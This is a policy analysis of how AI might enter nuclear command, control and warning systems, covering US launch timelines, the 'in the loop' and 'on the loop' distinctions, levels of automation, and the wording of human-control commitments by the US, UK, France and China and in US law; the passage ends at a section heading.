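# Human Control of Nuclear Decisions When AI Assists Command and Warning

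## How a warning becomes a nuclear launch order, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. All nine nuclear-armed states have some version of it, and the American version is the best documented. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts over 250 components, from infrared satellites to undersea cables, which the armed services added piece by piece from the 1950s onward without an overall design. The Pentagon is now replacing much of this equipment, which is one way artificial intelligence (AI) may enter the system.

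Political leaders have so far responded to that prospect mainly by promising that humans will make the final decision. Cortino and Murphy note that in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a leader facing that decision knows only what other people and their machines have already detected, filtered and summarised, so the value of the promise depends partly on how they handled that information in the minutes before.

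Every nuclear state wants its weapons to always fire when the legitimate leader orders it and never fire otherwise. These aims conflict because each extra check against a wrongful launch can also delay or block a rightful one. In *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of launch authority across the nine nuclear states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) call this the "always/never dilemma", a term they take from the political scientist Peter Feaver.

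US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists them, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired air force general Shanahan (2025), gives their definitions. Force management is assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. Planning is writing and revising plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring is collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events of interest. Decision-making covers the review and consultation that precede any use, and force direction is carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop. Force management and planning go on every day in peacetime, and a warning of attack starts the other three.

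### From the satellite to the silo

Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied the U.S. launch system for decades, reconstructed the American response minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The timings below are his, counted from the Russian launch.

At about minute 1, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of the rising rocket. The data go immediately to warning teams at several sites, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the US nuclear forces. By minute 4, the teams must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way. The Department of Defense divides this work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. That is, sensors report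 an event, staff and computers combine the reports with intelligence, officers check the automated displays by talking to the sensor sites, and the NORAD commander judges whether the attack is real.

If confidence is medium or high, the president gets a call between minutes 4 and 9. At minute 9 or 10, the STRATCOM commander describes the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, and makes a recommendation. Ground radars don't pick up the missiles until they are in mid-flight, between minutes 10 and 15.

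On Blair's account, the president is already hearing strike options before any radar has confirmed the satellite's report. US practice calls for two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar. This is known as dual phenomenology, and other accounts differ from Blair's on how it applies. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, no alert goes out until two independent systems have detected the threat. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, apply the test at the point where officers assess a threat as viable. The Department of Defense says only that two sources "help clarify the operational situation". Blair's timeline is compatible with a rule that governs the final assessment,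 but hardly with one that governs the first alert. If Blair is right, a president could begin weighing a nuclear strike based on one type of sensor and a few minutes of human judgement.

Chambers and colleagues describe several checks that should stop the process if the radars detect nothing. Analysts ask whether an attack makes sense given the state of the world, and a conference of officers and advisers compares independent sources, usually before the president joins. If they find that the warning was false, they can end the process at that point.

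If the radars confirm the warning, the president holds an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They advise the president, who makes the decision. Blair adds that some of them may not get on the line in time, and that those who do listen in silence unless the president asks for their views. General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command for a launch, the Congressional Research Service (2021) reports. The defence secretary's role is less clear. None of Lewis and Tertrais's sources gives the secretary a veto, but they found some officials who put the secretary in the chain of command and others, including former secretary William Perry, who said the order can bypass the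 office altogether.

By about minute 17 the president tells the Pentagon's command centre which option to execute. An officer there issues a challenge code, and the president answers from a card that a presidential aide may carry. Between minutes 18 and 20 the centre sends a coded message of roughly 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare it with codes in their own safes. For land-based missiles, two officers in each of two underground capsules normally have to turn their keys together. The missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

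Several people therefore have to act together after minute 17. They check whether the order is genuine, but their task does not include checking whether the attack is real, and a missile in flight cannot be called back.

### Launch on warning

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, the option in the war plans to launch after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. US officials usually call it "launch under attack". Missile silos cannot move, their positions are known, and an accurate warhead can destroy the missile inside, so a president who wants to use those missiles in response to a large Russian strike has to order their launch during the incoming missiles' half-hour flight.

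Firing on warning is an old idea. A 1968 air force history, collected by the National Security Archive (2019), describes it as the best military answer to Soviet submarine-launched missiles. The collection also shows that the option entered official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. A 1975 RAND report in the same collection estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision.

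The president has only the part of the half hour between the start of the briefing and the deadline for ordering a launch. On Blair's figures, the last missile leaves its silo some ten minutes after the order, so the order must come by about minute 17. The briefing begins at minute 9 or 10, which leaves seven or eight minutes to listen, ask questions and choose. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best. Both are reconstructions by outside experts, and the gap between them gives a fair idea of how uncertain public knowledge is. Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. Stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast could leave even less time, since Blair thought they would probably reach their targets undetected.

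The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) that a president would seldom need to decide immediately and that most scenarios leave time to involve more people. Chambers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they work at a research institute that serves the Pentagon. They point out that successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on launch on warning, that a president can always wait, and that officials in a real crisis would move back and forth between assessing the situation and drawing up options. They still recommend keeping the option to launch on warning, arguing that it makes a disarming strike harder for Russia to plan.

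Blair's own timeline gives some support to the view that waiting is possible. US submarines begin firing only at minutes 35 to 40, after the first warheads have landed, and bombers take eight hours or more to attack. The deadline at minute 17 applies only to missiles in silos. Machine help is still most tempting for meeting that deadline, because software works in seconds and every other participant needs minutes.

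### Who decides in other states

Lewis and Tertrais described the arrangements below as they stood in early 2019, and secrecy leaves gaps in all of them.

Russian military doctrine gives the launch decision to the president. However, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly prepare the authorisation together, and the General Staff holds the launch codes. It is unclear whether the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff could block a launch by refusing to cooperate. Russia also has a last-resort system, Perimetr, for use if nuclear explosions have occurred on its territory and contact with the leadership is lost.

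In the United Kingdom, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Two officials, one civilian and one military, authenticate the order, and pairs of people authenticate it again at each stage down to the submarine. Each prime minister also writes a letter of last resort to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if no government is left to give orders. The French president also decides alone and need not consult anyone. The head of the president's personal military staff reportedly confirms the order with a separate code, and a security chain independent of the forces checks that they carry out exactly what the president ordered. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France relies on submarines and aircraft. Neither country has the American pressure to launch silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them.

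China places its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission of the Communist Party and the state. Xi chairs the commission and was the only civilian among the seven members chosen in 2017, so Lewis and Tertrais infer that the launch decision would probably be his alone. For decades the country kept warheads apart from missiles and planned to retaliate after absorbing a strike, but this is changing. Erickson (2025), summarising the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), reports that a Chinese satellite takes about 90 seconds to detect an intercontinental missile launch and that the alert takes three to four minutes to reach a command centre. The Pentagon says China is aiming for an "early warning counterstrike", another term for launch on warning. China's own policy paper mentions improving early warning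 and rapid response but, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, does not confirm that aim.

### Where AI could enter

Computers have been part of this chain almost from the start. In the late 1950s SAGE, one of the first computer networks, linked American early warning to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Saltini and colleagues describe how software today raises an alert when a heat signature or flight path crosses a preset threshold, calculates where a missile will land, tracks the readiness of the forces, and composes the launch message once a human has decided to launch.

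Most of this long-used automation is rule-based. An engineer writes down the condition and the response, and an investigator can later find the rule that caused an alert. For a system that learns from data, developers instead supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match them. Such a system can pick up patterns that nobody could have written as a rule, but its reasons are harder to inspect, and it is harder to predict how it will behave on an event unlike its examples. The current argument over AI in nuclear command is mostly about learning systems, though a badly chosen threshold in a rule-based system can mislead an officer too.

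These systems have the most potential uses in situation monitoring. Classifiers, which sort images or signals into categories, could look for mobile launchers in satellite photographs or distinguish warheads from decoys. Days before any launch, forecasting models could search for departures from an adversary's routine. Chambers and colleagues wanted to improve this kind of early warning because American attention to it had faded since the Cold War. They thought false positives would be fairly harmless because an early hint would prompt planning rather than a strike.

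Data fusion merges reports from many sensors into one picture. It can cancel out the noise in any single instrument and keep working when one fails, but it can also hide whether the sensors agree. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found Chinese military researchers using machine learning to turn several sensors' data into a single verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile. An officer who receives only that verdict, even with a high confidence score, may be unable to tell whether satellite and radar each detected the missile or whether one strong signal produced the result. The officer then has one confirmation instead of two independent ones. Richter and Tom do not know whether China keeps a separate check, but they say that assessing each type of sensor separately would preserve one.

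Saltini and colleagues expect planning tools to keep generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence arrives, whereas older software worked from fixed flight profiles. Force direction could use AI to route messages around damaged links and to detect intruders in networks that increasingly resemble the internet. Detecting intruders matters because, as Cortino and Murphy warn, an attacker could use AI to corrupt sensor data or the orders themselves. In force management, the natural uses are routine, such as predicting which part of a missile or radar will fail next.

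The software comes closest to the president at the decision-making stage. A decision support system gathers, interprets or ranks information or options for a person who then decides. In 2019, a president in the most hurried case would still have received the assessment by voice or video link, with fewer visual aids than forecasters provide for a hurricane. The air force was leading work on a better tool. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language, could summarise reports or draft options, but in September 2025 Shanahan judged them too brittle and opaque for this. Shanahan also worries that an analyst in an ordinary intelligence office could use a language model and pass the result into a larger assessment. The people briefing the president would then never learn that AI had a part in it. More capable models would not remove that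 problem, and Shanahan wants analysts to disclose such use. Which of these tools any state has fielded is largely secret.

Whether such a tool helps depends on the person reading it as well as on its accuracy. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and stress to make it worse. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's output when following it would be better. At minute 4, a duty officer with automation bias might report high confidence in an attack that is not happening, and one with algorithm aversion might dismiss a correct finding that the alarm is false.

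## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean at each step

In discussions of human control of weapons, "the loop" usually means the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a control system repeats. A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a specified action until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and no person can intervene in time.

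A sailor operating a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles is in the loop if the gun fires only when the sailor approves the shot. If the gun instead fires at whatever its software classifies as an incoming missile unless the sailor switches it off, the sailor is on the loop. When a missile comes too fast for the sailor to react, the sailor is out of the loop, even if the console has an off switch.

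### Terms made for weapons

The campaign group Human Rights Watch helped to spread the three terms in *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. Two days later, the Department of Defense issued the first US policy on the subject, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

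The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. The match is loose, because a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets and time the shot, as long as a person chooses which ones to hit.

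The same machine can also change category. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", while its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final call on each attack. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that such labels do not describe how systems behave. Their example is a munition that circles while it looks for a target and may switch between waiting for approval and acting alone as the mission changes. A loop label therefore describes how a machine is used, so a government that had promised a human in the loop could break that promise by changing a setting.

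None of the Pentagon's categories covers software that warns an officer of an attack under way, because the 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new definition should include the software that selects targets and directs forces as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. Even that broader definition would leave out software that only detects and assesses.

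### One action or a chain

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a single action, such as firing at a target. A nuclear decision is a chain of actions, from the satellite's first report to the turning of the launch keys. A person can be in the loop for one action and out of it for another, so "a human in the loop" is ambiguous until someone names the action.

A US Senate bill shows how much depends on which step a rule names. The draft defence bill, which the Armed Services Committee finished in June, would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It would not forbid the use of AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. On a plain reading of the committee's draft, software could assess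 the attack and draw up the target list as long as the president gave the order. Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October, according to Price (2026) in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

### Rating each task separately

Engineers had a finer vocabulary long before this debate. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remote-controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded the scale in 2000. Slightly shortened, their version has the computer do the following:

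1. offer no help, so that the person decides and acts alone
2. offer a complete set of options
3. narrow the options to a few
4. suggest one option
5. carry out its suggestion if the person approves
6. give the person a limited time to veto before it acts
7. act, then always inform the person
8. act, and inform the person only on request
9. act, and inform the person only if its own rules call for it
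10. decide and act on everything, ignoring the person

A human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upward, the person learns of the action only after the system has taken it, so for a missile launch they are out of the loop. In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the 2000 version the person has only a restricted time to do so.

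Most of the scale concerns choosing and acting, but machines also gather and interpret information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed rating four tasks separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In gathering information, they ranked filtering as a higher level of automation than highlighting important items, because filtering may remove the other items from view. In analysis, they ranked combining several readings into one value above projecting a single reading forward in time.

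The table applies their scheme to the nuclear chain. The last column shows where US practice falls in the scheme, according to the public accounts by Blair and by Saltini and colleagues.

| Task | Little automation | Heavy automation | US practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Officers watch raw satellite and radar data | Software picks out events and discards the rest before anyone looks | Heavy: satellites detect launches by themselves, and software raises an alert when a signal crosses a threshold |
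| Analysing it | Staff compare reports from separate sensors and judge whether an attack is real | Software merges all reports into one verdict with a confidence score | Mixed: computers calculate where missiles will land, but officers judge whether the attack is real |
| Choosing an action | Advisers present the options and the president weighs them | Software puts forward one option and adopts it unless someone objects | Light: a commander recommends and the president chooses |
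| Carrying it out | People write, send and check the order and turn the keys | Software sends the order and fires the missiles with no further human act | Mixed: software composes the message, officers authenticate it and crews turn the keys |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended little automation for choices where an error would have severe consequences, but accepted a good deal of it in gathering and analyzing information, provided the software was reliable. That condition is hard to meet in nuclear warning because no system has had to detect a real nuclear attack, so designers can learn only from tests, exercises and false alarms.

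### Approval without evidence

Suppose a state requires the president's approval for every launch but automates analysis almost completely. At minute 1 a faulty satellite reports forty missiles. By minute 15 the ground radars should detect them, but they detect nothing. The software that merges the reports has learned from exercises that radars often lose targets to jamming, so it gives the lack of detections little weight. The president sees a screen showing an attack confirmed with 93 per cent confidence, a recommended response and two minutes to answer, and approves the response.

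The launch order was at level 5 on the ten-level scale, with a human in the loop, but nobody was in the loop for the analysis. The software weighed the satellite's report of an attack against the radars' negative report and passed on only the result. If the attack had been real and the radars had agreed with the satellite, the screen might have looked the same. A president who relied on it would then have given the same answer in both cases, so the president's approval would not have protected against this kind of error.

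A president knows things that are not on the screen, such as whether relations with the supposed attacker are calm. But if the analysts and commanders are all looking at the same verdict, a conference adds no evidence from the sensors. Assessing each sensor separately, as Richter and Tom favour, would do more good than adding another approval, although both designs would have a human in the loop.

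In one reported case from conventional war, human approval became close to a formality. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, draw on +972 magazine's investigation of software that the Israeli military allegedly used to list bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was male. The hurry came from superiors who wanted more targets, and a nuclear crisis would differ in most other ways. Still, a person approved each strike, which is all that "in the loop" requires. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues for this reason that the phrase gives a false sense of security.

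### What a veto is worth

With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless somebody stops it. How much that matters depends on the step.

With a human on the loop at the warning step, software would send out the alert and summon the emergency conference while an officer watched and could call them off. American software already raises alerts by itself, and warning teams can still report a few minutes later that they have no confidence in them. An officer can withdraw a mistaken alert but perhaps not undo all of its effects. Another state may have noticed bombers moving, and a president who has just heard the word "attack" may read the next report differently.

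For ranking options, software would keep reordering the list that reaches the president, and a planner could overrule it. The planner will probably notice a bad option at the top, but will find it much harder to notice that the software has dropped a good one, such as waiting for the radars, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

With a human on the loop at launch, the system would send the order at the end of a countdown unless someone cancelled it. People usually cite Russia's Perimetr as an example, although accounts differ on how much it does without a person. This arrangement differs most importantly from a human in the loop when nobody answers. If the president is unreachable, the missiles stay in their silos when a launch needs approval but fly when only a veto can stop it. In the terms of the always/never dilemma, a human in the loop raises the risk that weapons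 fail to fire when they should, while a human on the loop raises the risk that they fire when they should not.

A veto also takes time, because the supervisor has to receive the notice, understand the situation and act before the countdown ends. Suppose software announced at minute 9 that it would send the launch order at minute 12. On Blair's timeline, the ground radars may have nothing to report until minute 15, so evidence of a false alarm might not be available until after the software had sent the order. Without that evidence, even a quick-thinking supervisor could only guess, cancel every launch and make the automatic system pointless, or never cancel and add no protection.

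Amoroso and colleagues add that checking an AI warning takes time, which may use up whatever time the software saved. Even a very accurate system can make a rare mistake, and someone has to rule that out before a nuclear response. This takes longer if the software cannot explain its result. They reason from the general limits of machine learning and give no timings, so it remains unclear how much time would be left.

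The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can step in before unacceptable damage occurs. Nobody can call back a nuclear missile in flight, so a launch system would fit that definition only if the operator could recognise a false alarm before the missile left. The department's directive is most lenient towards supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against threats such as incoming missiles, where a mistaken shot can kill people but does not start a nuclear war.

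### Meaningful human control

In 2013 the British group Article 36 raised the same worry about autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues credit the group with distinguishing meaningful from perfunctory control. Human control is meaningful when the person has the information, time, understanding and authority to decide otherwise. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, reports that 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement to UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. The states did not necessarily mean the same thing by the term, and Just Security finds it as ambiguous as the alternatives.

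In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely, using two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

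Tracking fails in the faulty satellite example because the most important fact, that no missiles were coming, made no difference to the launch, even though the radars had picked up evidence of it. Tracing probably fails too, since the president was responsible but did not know how the software treated a silent radar, and the engineers who knew had no part in the decision. Neither condition requires anyone to approve the action when it happens, so a ship's gun could satisfy both without anyone approving each shot, and a launch system can fail both even with a human in the loop. Tracking matters more for nuclear weapons because knowing whom to blame is of little use after a nuclear war.

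The US government instead prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase its directive has used since 2012. According to Just Security, the American delegation to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity when it revised the directive. The British government uses both vocabularies. The Cove quotes "appropriate human oversight" from one defence document and "meaningful human control" from another.

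Kahn defends the American wording because it fits every kind of system and leaves people responsible for all of them. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more safely than a person can. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible. This is a good argument against requiring human approval everywhere. It applies poorly to nuclear warning, because it depends on navies launching aircraft often enough to know how frequently the computer is wrong.

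A flexible standard is also weak because an official could cite a missile's short flight time as a reason to accept less human judgement. Just Security lists the time available as one of the factors that set the appropriate level of judgement. But the short flight time could equally be a reason to stop planning to launch on warning.

The two camps come closer when they list what a person must be able to do. The Senate committee's draft would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system gives them adequate data and keeps records of how it selected targets. For decision support, Amoroso and colleagues ask that people be able to judge whether the machine's findings are true, weigh its recommendations, foresee the effects of acting on them and reject its advice. For a nuclear decision, these demands suggest six conditions that a state could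 test in exercises:

- The officers who assess an attack and the leader who responds to it can see what each kind of sensor reported before software merged the reports. Examiners can silence one sensor and check whether the leader finds out.
- The time between the briefing and the deadline is longer than trained staff need to find an error that examiners have planted.
- Warning officers can say in advance which situations are likely to mislead the software.
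- An officer can report no confidence against the machine's verdict without having to prove it wrong, and exercise records show that some officers do.
- If nobody answers or a link fails, nothing launches.
- Logs allow an investigator to work out what the software showed, to whom and when.

The condition on time is the hardest to meet, because launch on warning leaves an American president only minutes to decide. Giving up launch on warning would remove that deadline. The rule that silence must never cause a launch also has a drawback, because a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want its forces to retaliate even if no order comes. Britain's letters of last resort address that fear while keeping a person in the loop. All six tests require access to a state's own exercises and equipment, so a rival government would find it very hard to check the results.

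## The case for a human launch decision with AI support elsewhere

Most nuclear-armed governments that have spoken on the subject ask for less than those six conditions. They hold that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but that AI may help watch for attacks, draw up options, protect networks and route messages. Many of the American officers responsible for the nuclear forces agree and have argued for this position publicly.

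### The commanders' argument

Their argument starts with the amount of data. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said that growing threats, a flood of sensor data and worries about cyberattack made AI a necessity (TechSpot, 2024). A month later he said that STRATCOM needed AI to save "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor" (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). If analysts have no time to examine most of what the sensors collect, and no software examines it either, they can miss evidence that an attack is real or that an alarm is false. Chris Adams, a manager at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, argued that AI could also collate what the ageing system's hundreds of separately built parts produce, though his company stands to gain from such work.

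Cotton also wanted faster planning. If a president asked STRATCOM for something specific, Cotton would currently have to reply that his staff needed a couple of hours to work out how to do it. He would much rather ask for a couple of minutes. Launching on warning leaves no time for a two-hour plan, so the president can then choose only from options that planners wrote in advance. A tool that worked in minutes could add a smaller strike, or one that avoided a particular city. In a slower crisis, it would let staff rework the options several times before anyone had to choose. Cotton calls this benefit "decision space".

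Cotton's example leaves out a drawback of planning in minutes. During those two hours, people may notice that a plan is unlawful or that the adversary could mistake it for something larger. Unless software caught such problems too, the president would gain a new option that nobody had examined.

Supporters also expect a better-informed leader to be less likely to retaliate against an attack that isn't happening and less likely to dismiss a real one. This holds only if the software is accurate on events it has rarely or never handled. But the general division of labour is close to what Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended.

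Competition with rivals is another argument for AI support. Major General Ty Neuman, who directed planning at the command that runs the US Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told a 2025 symposium that if the United States failed to consider AI, "then we're going to lose, and I'm not interested in losing". Richter and Tom found research in China that gives this worry some basis. The argument is most convincing for network defence, since an attacker that uses AI to corrupt sensor data or orders may work too quickly for people to find the intrusion by hand. Neuman gave a similar example. An order from the president to the forces could travel by many routes, some of them compromised, and he said that a human operator would be unable to tell which was safest.

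Competition with rivals is a weaker reason to speed up the choice of a response. American submarines could still retaliate after a slow decision. A rival's adoption of AI also would not shorten missile flight time, which limits how long the United States has to launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit.

The final argument concerns responsibility. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the air force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, told the same symposium that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. That decision involves choosing how many people to kill and what to risk in return, which more sensor data cannot settle. Voters and legislators who survive can hold a president accountable for the choice, but they cannot hold a computer program accountable, and its designers never had the authority to choose.

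Requiring a human decision only at launch is also practical. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would have to distinguish AI from the software that has helped with warning since the 1950s, and a government would have to describe secret equipment to show that it complied. But a leader can promise in one sentence that a human will make the launch decision, and an adversary can make the same promise without revealing anything.

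### The wording of the promises

In 2022 Britain promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control in a defence AI strategy, and the United States did so in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The same year both made the promise jointly with France in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. TechSpot reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said all three countries had committed themselves to human control and that Washington would welcome similar statements from China and Russia.

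China took a step in that direction on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed human control (quoted in Erica Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). A month later, Congress put a related principle into law (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The latest version is an understanding that Xi and President Donald Trump reached in November 2026, which the public knows mainly from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

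| Commitment | Words on human control | What they cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." | Warning, advice and launch, and also ending nuclear use | Which actions count as critical |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Control of the weapons by elected leaders | How far software may shape what those leaders know |
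| US, British and French paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Warning, advice and launch in all three countries | Which actions are critical, and whether a person must approve them or only take some part |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The choice to use the weapons | Warning, the list of options and the sending of the order |
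| US law, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the president's order | How the president reaches the decision |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, in Bessent's words | No major military operation "without a human being involved" | Conventional as well as nuclear operations | Which operations are major, and what the human does |

The word "informing" makes the largest difference between the two wordings. In the example of the faulty satellite, software merged the sensor reports, so the president did not see that the radars had detected nothing. Under the phrase that Britain, France and the United States share, a critic could argue that merging the reports was an action critical to informing the decision, and that a person should have controlled it. The Biden–Xi wording does not support that argument, because the president did control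 the decision.

Even the broad phrase allows a lot of automation, since none of the three governments has published a list of critical actions. American software already raises the alert by itself. Either the US government does not count this as critical, or it regards the warning teams' judgement a few minutes later as enough human control, and the phrase permits both readings. The second reading could also allow a future system that gave the warning teams only its own conclusion to judge.

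Britain's promise specifies that human control must be "political", so an officer who launched without instructions from the prime minister would break it, even though a human made the decision. The letters of last resort arguably satisfy it, since a prime minister wrote the instructions. The Biden–Xi wording doesn't specify which humans must be in control, so either country could delegate the decision to a general and still comply.

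The language has tended to narrow as more states have agreed to it. In February 2023 the United States published a draft declaration on military AI that contained the broad phrase about informing and executing. The version that dozens of states endorsed from that November had no nuclear clause. A year later China accepted human control over only "the decision". The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp had argued for such an agreement with China, and they call it a valuable first step with much work still to do (Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*). The narrow wording does exclude a machine that launches on its own, and China had not previously joined the United States in ruling that out.

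### What American law requires

Biden signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. In section 1638, Congress gives its opinion that AI can make communications and early warning networks more secure, make planning more efficient and improve the computer models that help maintain the stockpile. It adds that these tools need particular care so that they do not expose the country's most critical strategic assets. It then declares a national policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and names three: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions.

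"Positive" is a stronger word here than "control". Suppose software announced a strike and sent the order unless an officer cancelled it within three minutes. A government could say that the officer had control, because the officer could have stopped the launch, but it could hardly call the officer's silence a positive action. On a plain reading, then, the policy requires a human in the loop to carry out a launch, and a human on the loop is not enough. The policy is clearer about this than the diplomatic statements are.

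The provision is narrow in other ways. It covers the execution of presidential decisions and assumes that a president has made one. It sets no standard for the warning or advice the president receives. It uses "should" where a prohibition would use "shall", and it contains no penalty, test or duty to report. The campaign group Encode helped to develop the provision. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls the provision the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and credits it with keeping final authorisation firmly in human hands. Congress assumed that humans would keep final authorisation, but the operative words apply to the steps after it.

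The Senate committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027 would fill part of this gap by forbidding the use of AI for the decision to launch. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the bill would also write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgement, testing requirements and a central record of incidents. It would order the Pentagon to build a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed", and to assess whether reliance on AI is eroding essential military skills. That assessment matters because an officer who no longer practises comparing radar and satellite reports by hand will be a poor check on software that does it automatically.

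By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December, so the fiscal 2027 provisions were not yet law at that point. If Congress enacts the committee's ban alongside section 1638, American law will cover the decision and its execution, but informing the decision, the third element of the 2022 promise, will still rest on policy that a president can change.

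### States that have promised less

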